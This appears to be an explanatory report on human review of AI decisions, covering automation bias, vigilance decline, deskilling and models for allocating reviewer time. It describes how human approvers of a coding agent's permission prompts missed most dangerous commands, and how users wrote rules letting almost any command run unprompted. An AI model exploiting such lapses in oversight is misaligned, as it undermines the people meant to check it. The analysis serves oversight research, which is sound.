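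Telling people how they are doing reduces the vigilance decrement, but Caruso and colleagues found that telling searchers after every case whether they were right makes the low-prevalence effect larger. When errors are rare, people are nearly always told that there was nothing to find, so they learn to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues therefore suspect that laboratory studies with constant feedback overstate the low-prevalence effect in workplaces where people seldom learn the outcome.

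Reviewers who work without feedback may start to flag too much. When people sort items into categories, they tend to widen a category as clear examples of it become scarcer, so a reviewer who rarely sees a wrong claim might begin to flag claims that are only badly worded. In visual search, though, withholding feedback has mostly kept people from becoming stricter about what they report as a target, without making them more lenient than before.

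### When the machine has already answered

The people who watched Mackworth's clock had no machine suggesting an answer. A reviewer who has one can make two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following the machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer who confirms the woman's refusal with the payslip open has made an error of commission.

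Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. In one study, every pilot who received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut down an engine followed the instruction. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce the engine's power to idle after such an alert, not shut it down. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that identified possible conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer controllers noticed a conflict than when they had handled the traffic without it. Without that comparison, they might have missed the conflict simply because it was rare or came late in the session.

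*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites two studies of radiologists. Bernstein and colleagues (2023) found that incorrect AI outputs led radiologists away from decisions they would otherwise have got right. Yu and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of AI assistance varied among radiologists and that it made some of them perform worse.

Poor accuracy on cases that the AI gets wrong doesn't by itself show automation bias, because those cases may also be hard for readers working without AI. Researchers need to know how readers do on the same cases without advice, and ideally with correct advice too.

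Some deference to the system is also reasonable. At the agency it is right 98% of the time, so its decision is good evidence about a claim, and a reviewer who ignored it would raise more false alarms. Deference becomes a bias when she gives the decision more weight than the system's record justifies, or lets it replace evidence she could easily check. The overall 98% may also be a poor guide to the system's accuracy on claims that involve back pay.

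Neither teamwork nor training has reliably prevented reviewers from missing errors. Crews were no better than individuals at noticing problems that an automated device had missed. In some studies, training reduced errors of commission but not omission, though it did reduce omissions among student pilots. People monitor a system more closely when its reliability varies than when it stays constant, which suggests that a long run of correct decisions makes the next error harder to catch.

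### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

All three effects can occur together when people use coding agents. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports a test of how well people handle these requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no actual effect.

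Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The automated alternative blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic sells it and so has a commercial interest in the result.

The commands were clearly dangerous, so poor judgment probably does not explain most of the misses. More likely, many testers did not read the request or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused safe commands, so we cannot calculate their sensitivity or threshold. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of permission requests. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, then after 50 requests they were hardly more likely to stop a dangerous command than a safe one. However, paid testers may behave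 differently from ordinary users.

The test cannot establish that the fall from 17% to 5% is a vigilance decrement, though it looks like one. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through more than 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start. A tester who had seen 50 safe commands also had good reason to think dangerous ones were rare, and every command came from a machine that had made no visible mistake. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give some testers a break, show others dangerous commands more often, and tell a third group that a colleague had written the commands.

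Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. But when most commands are safe, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve by reflex. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a user who judged every request perfectly would approve 99.9%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, gave a figure of 93%. The rise to 97% could equally mean that the agent improved or that users stopped reading.

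Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of commands, so they evidently do push back when they see a reason to. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and they may reject one because they want a different design rather than because it contains an error. We can infer from these rates that people treat plans and commands differently, but not how many dangerous commands they miss in their own work.

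### Missing errors on purpose

Under the economic theory of rational inattention, even a careful person would miss many rare errors. Paying attention takes effort, so a person chooses how much to learn about a case before deciding, and stops when further checking would take more effort than it is worth. In the earlier calculation, the reviewer's sensitivity was fixed and only her threshold changed, but here she also chooses how hard to look.

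In the usual version of the theory, the cost of attention is proportional to the uncertainty it removes. Suppose that a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, and that the reviewer finds it worth checking each decision until she is 99% sure whether it is right. We can then use the theory to calculate the share of errors she catches.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Share of errors caught |
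|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 2% | 51% |
| 1% or less | 0% |

At an error rate of 1%, she is already 99% sure that a claim is correct before she opens it, so she approves it unread. She hasn't become tired or careless, and paying attention takes her the same effort in every row. If missed errors had worse consequences, she would start reading claims at lower error rates than she does now.

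Qi and Wang summarise a model by Boyacı, Çanyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) in which a person with limited cognitive capacity makes judgments with input from a machine. The machine's input can improve overall accuracy, but it also changes which kinds of mistake people make and how much effort they put in. An organisation that introduces AI could therefore make fewer mistakes overall while its reviewers miss more of one kind.

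In Qi and Wang's model, a worker divides limited effort among projects that she completes with an AI system. If she judges the system's ability correctly, she can safely spend less effort on each project as the system improves, but if she overrates it, she cuts back too far. Over some range of ability, a better system then produces worse joint results. Her choice of effort is sensible given what she believes, so correcting the belief would help her more than telling her to concentrate.

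Some psychologists interpret the laboratory effects in a similar way. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that people may adopt a stricter threshold for reporting a signal during a watch because they learn how rare signals are. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* notes that Evans and colleagues thought the response to low prevalence was probably adaptive in most circumstances, but less so in medical screening. Users of Claude Code also economise deliberately. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt for approval. But nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, so they are hard to defend as a careful choice of what to ignore.

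Rational inattention predicts that people will look harder when more is at stake. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards improved detection of rare targets, although rarity affected detection more than reward did. This counts against the idea that people cannot see rare targets, but it is weak evidence that they choose optimally how much attention to give, since a biased person might also try harder for a reward.

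Breaks provide a better test of why performance declines over time. A tester who starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are might reasonably put the chance that the next one is dangerous at one in seven after five safe commands, and one in 52 after fifty. She would then read less and less closely even if she never tired. She learns nothing new about that chance during a break, so if learning alone caused the decline, her performance should stay low afterwards. In Mackworth's experiment, performance recovered fully after a break, which points to fatigue or boredom. A defender of the theory can reply that attention had come to require more effort and that the break reversed this. Unless someone measures that effort separately, the theory can fit almost any result.

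If the agency displayed the back pay in large type beside the refusal, a reviewer who read both and still followed the letter would have saved no effort by doing so, and her mistake would be harder to explain as a choice to save effort. Her confidence would also help distinguish bias from such a choice. Someone who chooses to skim knows it and should expect to miss things, whereas the people in the coding-agent experiment described earlier were confident in checks that had missed the defects. Bias also explains the pilots who shut down an engine, against the policy they themselves described, better than a deliberate saving of effort does.

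We can't tell from the Anthropic test which of the two explanations is right, because the testers had little to lose. Approving a command without reading it was arguably sensible for someone paid to finish a coding exercise on someone else's machine. A developer with a live customer database has much more reason to read. Researchers running a fair test would put something that valuable at risk, state how often dangerous commands occur, and also count refusals of safe commands.

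## Expertise: who can judge the output, and how the skill is kept

A reviewer who doesn't know that the rule counts only regular income will confirm the woman's refusal, even when rested, with the payslip open and no deadline. The reviewer could look up the rule, but nothing in the letter suggests that she needs to. In signal detection terms, her sensitivity to this kind of error is zero, because wrong decisions look no more suspicious to her than correct ones. If she were equally blind to every kind of error, she could catch more only by rejecting more decisions at random. To catch 70% of the six errors in a day's 300 decisions, she would also have to reject 70% of the 294 correct ones, or about 206. Longer hours would let her review more decisions but no more accurately, and a second reviewer with the same gap in knowledge would also confirm the refusal.

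### Answers that take years to check

A doctor who examines a patient's colon and finds nothing can't tell from the result whether they missed a growth, and any resulting cancer may not appear for years. Hospitals therefore track the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* cites research linking higher rates to fewer later cancers and deaths. Hospitals can use the rate to judge a doctor's work over hundreds of examinations, but not to tell whether the doctor did any single one well.

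Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, count slow feedback among the limits on how much AI output people can verify. They observe that the first widely adopted AI tools produced things a person can check in seconds, such as images and short pieces of code. If the benefits agency used AI to choose training courses for job seekers, it might wait two years to learn who had found lasting work. Until then, it would depend on staff who had followed enough earlier cases to recognise a poor match. A trainee would wait the same two years to learn whether her own judgments were right, so expertise would be harder to acquire in the work where the agency most needs it.

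Even when results arrive, people may not be able to trace them to a decision. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) compares five occupations by how easily someone can prove a fault afterwards. It places software near the top, because tests and version records tie a defect to a particular change, and child protection at the bottom, because several agencies share responsibility for what happens to a child. These placements are rough and not based on measurements.

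### Bainbridge's ironies

Expertise grows with practice and fades with disuse. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge worked out what this means for people who supervise machines. She wrote mainly about industrial plants in which a computer ran the process and an operator watched it, ready to take over.

She starts from the fact that physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, since people retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often. Yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. He should then be more skilled than average, but automation has taken away the work that would have kept him in practice.

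Bainbridge thought that monitoring raised the same difficulty as taking over, though it looks easier. The operator must know what correct behaviour looks like, but the computer is there because it does the job better than he can. If it weighs more factors than a person could, and faster, he cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and she also worried that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would have no way to acquire. She thought classroom teaching would not fill the gap, because people neither understand nor remember much of a theory they have not practised. At one plant she knew of, operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

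Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may require the largest investment in training.

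She argues from studies of process control and does not measure any loss of skill. Claims review also differs from plant operation in an important way, because an operator may watch for months without touching the controls, while a reviewer judges every case she opens. Whether people keep their skill in a job that consists of checking depends on how much they learn from it.

### An equation for experience

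Catalini and colleagues turn a similar argument into an equation, as part of a wider model of an economy in which people verify what machines produce:

change in experience = δ × education^*a* × (routine work + σ × simulated practice)^(1 − *a*) − *d* × experience

The three inputs are measured in hours. δ is the rate at which those hours turn into experience, and *d* is the share of existing experience lost in each period. σ is the fidelity of simulated practice, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as real work). The exponent *a* (γ in the paper) is the weight of theory relative to practice.

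Suppose *a* is 0.3 and automation removes 90% of junior staff's routine work. New experience then accumulates at 0.1^0.7, or 20%, of its former rate, and the stock eventually settles at 20% of its old level. Two hours of simulation with a fidelity of 0.5 could replace each hour of lost work. Education alone could make up the loss only if teaching hours rose 215-fold.

Catalini and colleagues say that no amount of education can fully replace lost practice. Their equation implies this only if practice falls to zero. Otherwise the answer depends on *a*, which they do not estimate. If theory and practice had equal weight, ten times the teaching would be enough. They are hopeful about simulation, because AI could generate practice cases suited to each trainee. But society would have to set aside time for it, and trainees who once earned a wage while learning might have to pay to practise.

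Hours spent checking AI output earn no credit in the equation. On this account, juniors learn by doing routine work beside an expert and seeing which details she looks at and which she ignores. A junior helping to decide ordinary claims, for example, would see an experienced colleague turn straight to the payslip. If the system decides those claims, he may never learn why she looks there.

### How many cases a person must work

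Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, derive the smallest share of cases that a person must work to keep her skill from declining. Let *h* be that share, π the AI's failure rate, φ the learning from each failure she meets, and γ the rate at which skill erodes when she leaves cases to the AI. She learns from the failures among the cases she works, which is φ*h*π, and loses skill on the cases she doesn't work, which is γ(1 − *h*). The model multiplies both terms by how often the AI works and by how far her skill falls short of the AI's, so those factors cancel. Her skill holds steady when the two are equal:

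φ*h*π = γ(1 − *h*), which gives *h* = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

As the AI improves, π falls and *h* rises. A person who sees fewer failures learns less from each hundred cases she works, but the cases she leaves to the machine erode her skill at the same rate as before.

Singh and colleagues count both deep review and hands-on work towards *h*. Bauer, who uses the same formula, counts cases in which a person works through the problem instead of approving the AI's answer. He adds a term for what a person learns from cases the AI gets right. The table uses illustrative values of 1 for φ and 0.05 for γ.

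| AI failure rate | Share to work if correct cases teach nothing | If they teach 1% as much as failures | If they teach 10% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 46% | 26% |
| 2% | 71% | 63% | 30% |
| 1% | 83% | 72% | 31% |
| 0.5% | 91% | 77% | 32% |

If reviewers learn nothing from correct cases, a reviewer at the agency, where the system gets 2% of claims wrong, must work 71% of her claims herself. Suppose working a claim in full takes 12 minutes and reviewing one takes six. In her six-hour day she could then work 25 claims and review ten more, so maintaining her expertise would reduce the number she gets through from 60 to 35.

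The required share rises much less as the AI improves if reviewers learn even a little from correct cases. At a failure rate of 0.5%, correct cases outnumber failures 199 to one, so small lessons add up. If reviewers learn 10% as much from a correct case as from a failure, the required share rises only from 26% to 32% as the AI improves tenfold. It doesn't depend on the failure rate at all if they learn as much from correct cases as from failures.

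Bauer thinks that people learn very little from correct output, and cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) with inexperienced readers of mammograms. The readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. This is strong evidence that a suggestion can mislead people, but the experiment didn't measure what they learn from checking a correct one, which Bauer calls the most valuable quantity to estimate.

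How much a reviewer learns probably depends on how they check. A reviewer who skims a letter and approves it may learn almost nothing, while a trainee who decides the claim before seeing the system's answer, and then compares the two, gets feedback on every case. Singh and colleagues list several workplace rules of this kind, including a minimum number of cases without AI before staff may use it and a requirement to commit to a judgment before consulting it. The oil company Shell, for example, has early-career employees frame a problem before they turn to AI. Such rules might preserve skill with far less unaided work than the zero-learning column suggests, though the paper doesn't test them.

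Two other assumptions affect the agency more than the choice of numbers. In the model, the AI fails openly and leaves the task to the worker, whereas the agency's system writes a confident letter whether it is right or wrong. If a reviewer notices only half the failures she meets, her required share rises from 71% to 83%. The formula also covers only people less capable than the AI. The model assumes that anyone at least as good as the AI keeps her skill however little she practises, so it leaves out any decline in the experts who could catch the AI's mistakes.

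An employer may not want to pay for the practice even if it accepts the formula. Singh and colleagues find that a firm whose workers cannot leave gives them less hands-on work as it expects the AI to become more reliable, because it will seldom need them. The firm therefore provides less practice even as the share needed to preserve skill rises. When workers can change jobs, some of the benefit of practice goes to their next employer. But skilled workers also prefer jobs that build their skills, so firms may shift practice from the least skilled staff, including beginners, to the most skilled.

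### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, which introduced AI software that marks suspicious growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors did without the software once they were used to it, by comparing colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

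*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced endoscopists, working without AI, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648, or 39 more. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for other factors.

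Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but nobody assigned doctors or patients at random. The review notes that the two periods could have differed in their patients or season, or been part of a longer trend. Rosenbluth reports in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that the doctors also performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the software arrived, which may have left less attention for each. Bauer reports that later correspondence disputed the causal interpretation and that the journal published a correction restoring a variable missing from the paper.

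Another figure suggests that loss of skill may not be the full explanation. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů* puts the detection rate at 25.3% with the software switched on, below the 28.4% that the same centres had achieved without it. Randomised trials had led doctors to expect an increase. Perhaps the doctors' skills had declined so far that the software could not make up the difference. But heavier workloads or a healthier group of patients would also lower detection rates, with or without the software, and some studies of routine practice have cast doubt on how much such software helps.

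Doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies are also unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may instead have searched less carefully once they were used to the software marking the screen for them. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by withdrawing the software and following the same doctors, since careful searching should recover faster than a lost skill.

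Other colonoscopy research suggests that working with AI may improve doctors' skills. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets that study's results as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the software over time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later did better when working independently. It covered only six endoscopists, so one unusually able trainee could account for much of the difference. The Polish result remains an early warning, and a hospital would be unwise to ignore it or to treat the six-percentage-point drop as an established effect of using AI.

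### Skills lost and skills never learned

Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes a study of accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. When the software was removed, many had forgotten how to do certain routine tasks. This long disuse is closer to Bainbridge's prediction than three months of colonoscopies, but forgetting a procedure is different from losing the judgment to spot a wrong result.

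Beginners may never acquire the skill. Researchers at Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to complete a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Qazinform reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the others 67%, and that the AI users had particular trouble finding and diagnosing errors. That is the ability a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the Polish comparison, but the study did not follow the engineers beyond one exercise.

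Engineers who left most of the solution to the assistant did worst, according to Centrum.cz, while those who took a more active part did better. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the more active ones may have been more able or more interested to begin with. Still, the pattern fits the idea that people learn from a correct answer when they have to work on it.

### Fewer junior jobs

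If expertise comes from routine work, a profession that stops hiring beginners will eventually run short of reviewers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), cited by Bauer, found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, and about 20% among young software developers. A relative decline compares one group with another, so it doesn't show how many jobs disappeared. A 16% relative decline could mean that young workers' employment stayed level while the comparison group's grew by 19%, or that it fell by 8% while the comparison group's grew by 10%.

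Catalini and colleagues regard such findings as consistent with their account of firms automating entry-level work. The findings are also consistent with causes unrelated to AI. A firm that hired too many programmers during the pandemic, or that now pays more to borrow, may cut recruitment first, because leaving a post empty is easier than dismissing someone. Beginners would suffer most, and hiring would fall especially sharply in software if that industry had expanded most. Some employers may also be hiring less because of what they expect AI to do later.

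Comparing younger and older workers in the same occupation at the same firm would rule out shocks that affect everyone there equally, but not an ordinary downturn that hits new recruits hardest. The case that AI caused the fall in junior hiring would be stronger if hiring fell soonest at firms that adopted AI early, and in the tasks they gave to it.

Singh and colleagues cite a study of customer support in which generative AI also raised productivity, mainly among less experienced agents, which could give an employer reason to hire more of them. But the number of junior jobs is only a rough guide to future expertise. A trainee who spends five years approving AI output may learn less than one who spends two years deciding cases, so a profession could keep all its junior posts and still produce fewer people able to judge the work.

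Employment figures would show a shortage of reviewers only after a delay. Suppose an agency has 100 qualified reviewers, and each year five retire and five trainees finish a five-year apprenticeship to replace them. If the agency stops recruiting trainees today, it will still have 100 reviewers in five years, because those already in training will continue to qualify. The number will first drop in the sixth year, to 95. Even if the agency resumes recruiting as soon as that happens, it will be down to 75 reviewers before the first new trainees qualify.

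## The value of checking one decision

An agency that is short of qualified reviewers has to decide which claims deserve their time. A review does good if the decision is wrong, the reviewer notices, and her correction prevents a loss. It does harm if the decision was right and she changes it. The expected value of reviewing one decision is therefore:

value of review = *p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *H*

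As before, *p* is the probability that the decision is wrong and *d* is the catch rate. *L* is the loss that a correction avoids, *f* is the false alarm rate and *H* is the harm from one false alarm. *L* is often smaller than the sum at stake, because some errors are discovered anyway. If a claimant would win her money back on appeal after two months, a review today spares her only those two months of hardship.

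If reviewers have enough time, the agency could review every claim for which this value exceeds the wages paid for the review. If they don't, the agency should divide this value by the minutes each review takes, then review the claims from the highest result down until the day ends.

### Ranking claims by value per minute

Suppose the benefits agency handles these types of claim, and ignore false alarms for now.

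| Type of claim | Chance of error | Loss per error | Catch rate | Minutes | Expected loss | Value of review | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: housing support | 1% | $5,000 | 80% | 10 | $50 | $40 | $4.00 |
| B: travel grant | 10% | $200 | 90% | 3 | $20 | $18 | $6.00 |
| C: self-employed claimant | 5% | $2,000 | 20% | 6 | $100 | $20 | $3.33 |

A manager who ranks claims by expected loss would check self-employed claimants first, then housing, then travel grants (C, A, B). Ranking by value per minute of review reverses the order (B, A, C). Errors about self-employed claimants cost the most overall, but reviewers find only one in five of them, perhaps because they can't interpret the business accounts that contain the evidence. A travel grant involves little money, but a reviewer can settle it in three minutes and seldom misses a mistake.

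The agency's five reviewers have 1,800 minutes a day in total. If 200 travel grants, 150 housing claims and 200 self-employed claims arrive, reviewers who rank them by value per minute can read all the grants and 120 of the housing claims, which prevents $8,400 of losses. If they rank by expected loss instead, they read all the self-employed claims and 60 housing claims, which prevents $6,400.

Under the better ranking, 30 housing claims are still waiting at the end of the day, so one more minute of review would prevent $4 of losses, which is the shadow price of review time. An hour-long meeting for all five reviewers costs the agency $1,200 in errors they would have caught, on top of wages. A sixth reviewer would prevent $1,400 of losses a day by finishing the housing claims and reading ten of the self-employed claims.

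Training can change the ranking. If reviewers learned enough accounting to catch more than 24% of errors about self-employed claimants, those claims would rank above housing, and at more than 36% they would rank first. A mistaken estimate of the catch rate could also change the ranking.

False alarms would also change the ranking. Suppose reviewers wrongly change 2% of correct decisions, and each change sets off a fraud inquiry that does $1,000 of harm. Reviewing a travel grant would then do $18 of expected harm, as much as it prevents, so travel grants would fall from first place to last. Housing claims would rank first, at about $2 per minute of review.

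Ranking by value per minute can also go wrong when little time is left. A reviewer with ten minutes could check one housing claim, and that check would be worth $40. If she follows the ranking, she first checks a travel grant, which is worth $18 and leaves too little time for the housing claim. Over a full day of short reviews, the loss from such choices is small.

The same reasoning applies to each further minute spent on a single case. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested it on AI reviewers checking drafts written by other AI systems. A full check took nine lookups and 27 minutes. With an error rate of 5%, skipping the check lost an expected 30 minutes, which implies that each missed error lost 600 minutes. A single lookup took three minutes and found 32% of the faulty drafts, leaving 68% of the expected 30-minute loss. The total was about 23 minutes, less than for a full check or no check.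 Yet almost every AI reviewer either checked fully or didn't check at all. The experiment did not test people, but an agency could make the same mistake by letting its staff choose only between a six-minute review and none.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food assistance, shows how much the time spent on each check affects the cost of review. It compares ordinary review guided by risk alone with a combined approach, in which staff also check errors that an AI system has flagged. Where both approaches reached their target, ordinary review cost a median of 8.0 times as much as the combined approach if checking a flag took two and a half minutes, but 4.2 times as much if it took ten. Staff could correct the same errors at either checking time.

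### When people are unsure too

Many organisations send people the cases the machine is least certain about. This uncertainty measures *p* at best, and gives no information about whether a person would do better.

If a missed error and a false alarm cost the same, the value of review simplifies to:

value of review = *L* × (chance of error before review − chance of error after review)

Suppose the system has a 40% chance of being wrong about a claim because the photograph of the payslip is illegible. A reviewer with the same photograph may be wrong just as often, in which case her review adds nothing. On a claim that involves back pay, the system might have only a 5% chance of error, but a reviewer who opens the payslip could cut that to 1%. Ranking claims by uncertainty would send her the first claim, even though reviewing the second would do more to reduce errors. This pattern may be common,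 because blurred images, missing records and ambiguous rules tend to make a case hard for both the system and the reviewer.

High error rates can reduce the value of review in another way. In the mathematical model in *Minimal Oversight* (2026), review contributes most when an AI agent is moderately competent. Reviewers rarely find errors in a very strong agent's work, and so much of a very weak agent's work needs redoing that they might as well do the task themselves.

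Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treated the division of work between people and machines as a problem of allocating human effort. In their framework an algorithm decides some cases alone, and people share a fixed budget of effort among the rest. Let *m*ᵢ be the machine's expected error on case *i*, and *h*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ) a person's expected error after *k*ᵢ units of effort, which can stand for time or for the number of doctors who look. With *s*ᵢ equal to 1 if people take the case and 0 if the machine does, the task is to:

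minimise Σ [(1 − *s*ᵢ) × *m*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ)], subject to Σ *s*ᵢ*k*ᵢ ≤ the effort available

The paper's simplest solution gives the same effort to every case that a human reviews. It scores each case by the human error minus the machine error and leaves the cases with the highest scores to the machine.

One study compared doctors with an algorithm at detecting eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. Assigning each image to whichever was likelier to be right lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from the roughly 5% of images on which doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm. The rest came from using the time doctors saved for second opinions on the images they still reviewed.

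Raghu and colleagues also tested ranking images by the algorithm's uncertainty only. This did better than either the algorithm or the doctors working alone, but predicting both the algorithm's and the doctors' errors gave larger gains, and ranking by their true errors gave the largest. Uncertainty identified 35% of images on which the algorithm made no mistakes, compared with 44% when they predicted both kinds of error.

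These results come from grades that doctors had already given. Unlike claims reviewers, the doctors had not seen the algorithm's answer, and none had spent a day grading only difficult images. The calculation therefore leaves out automation bias and fatigue, so a clinic might gain less.

### Learning to defer

A machine can also learn which cases to hand over to a person, which is called learning to defer. The person usually decides the case afresh instead of reviewing the machine's answer, but the comparison between machine error and human error is the same.

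Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained a model either to predict or to pass the case to a person. In the notation above, with a fixed charge *γ* for each case it passes on, the model learns to:

minimise Σ [(1 − *s*ᵢ) × *m*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ × (*h*ᵢ + *γ*)]

In an older method, rejection learning, the model incurs a fixed penalty for each case it declines, no matter who receives the case. Madras and colleagues proved that this is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case. The model's uncertainty is therefore enough to decide which cases to hand over only if the person is equally good at all of them. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, but if the doctor is even worse at it, the model should make the prediction even when it is uncertain. Similarly, if a doctor is biased against one group of patients,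 a less biased model should hand over fewer of that group's cases.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derived the rule that the machine should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best answer. They also allow a charge for consulting the expert, which can vary by case. An organisation could set this charge by multiplying the minutes a case needs by the shadow price per minute.

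Mozannar and Sontag train the part that predicts and the part that defers together, so that a model of limited ability can concentrate on the cases the expert handles less well. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that such a model will be weakest on the cases it was trained to hand over. If half the experts are off sick, the model has to decide those cases itself. An agency whose staffing varies would be safer with a model trained to handle every type of claim.

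### Putting reviewers' limits into the objective

None of this yet stops the machine from deferring more cases than people can handle. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, added a cap on the share of cases that people may take. They proved that the best policy is then to defer a case when:

*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ > *τ*

The threshold *τ* is zero if people can review every case on which they would do better, and it rises as the cap on cases tightens. It acts as a shadow price per case. If the limit is instead on total time, and case *i* takes *t*ᵢ minutes, the condition becomes (*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ) ÷ *t*ᵢ > *λ*, where *λ* is the shadow price of a minute. Weighting each error by its cost gives the earlier ranking that put travel grants first.

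An organisation can therefore cap reviewers' hours or charge each case for the time it uses, and it will make the same choices either way if it sets the charge correctly. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves a similar equivalence between limiting a language model's unnecessary refusals to answer questions and applying a fixed penalty to each one.

Alves and colleagues set a separate limit for each expert. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that decision-maker *j*, who may be a person or the machine, gets case *i* right, and let *A*ᵢⱼ be 1 if *j* receives it. The system then has to:

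maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ*A*ᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ *A*ᵢⱼ ≤ *H*ⱼ for each person and Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ = 1 for each case

Here *H*ⱼ is the number of cases that person *j* can take in a batch, such as a day's work. To account for unequal losses, the models that estimate these probabilities are trained with more weight on cases where an error causes a larger loss.

Limits on each reviewer's capacity change who should check which claims. Suppose a senior reviewer is right about 95% of simple claims and 90% of complex ones, while a junior is right about 90% and 60%. The senior is better at both, so without limits she would check everything. If there is one claim of each kind and each reviewer can check only one, the senior should take the complex claim, even though she is more accurate on simple ones. The pair then get 1.8 claims right on average, compared with 1.55 if they swapped.

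Alves and colleagues report that their method cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% in tests on applications for bank accounts. The applications and the nine fraud analysts in each test were simulated, and most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Their method applies workload limits when cases arrive, so it can adapt to who is at work that day. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead built the limits into training, according to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025).

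A fixed limit or threshold for review can still be wrong at a particular hour. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) notes that Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. In the paper's model, the system sends a post to a reviewer only if the loss this would avoid outweighs the delay to other posts, which the system estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. The threshold for review rises in busy hours and falls in quiet ones, when reviewers have time for posts that would not normally qualify.

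In their model, human reviewers always discover the truth, but the evidence on attention and expertise contradicts this. The model does include a benefit that the value formula omits, which is that each review also gives the system information about similar posts. An agency that reads only its highest-ranked claims never learns whether its estimates for the rest are right, which is one reason to check some claims at random.

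### Harm that nobody can undo

Irreversible harm gets some priority in the value formula because it increases *L*. An appeal can restore a benefit but not a home the claimant has already lost, so a review that prevents an eviction avoids a larger loss than one that prevents a late payment.

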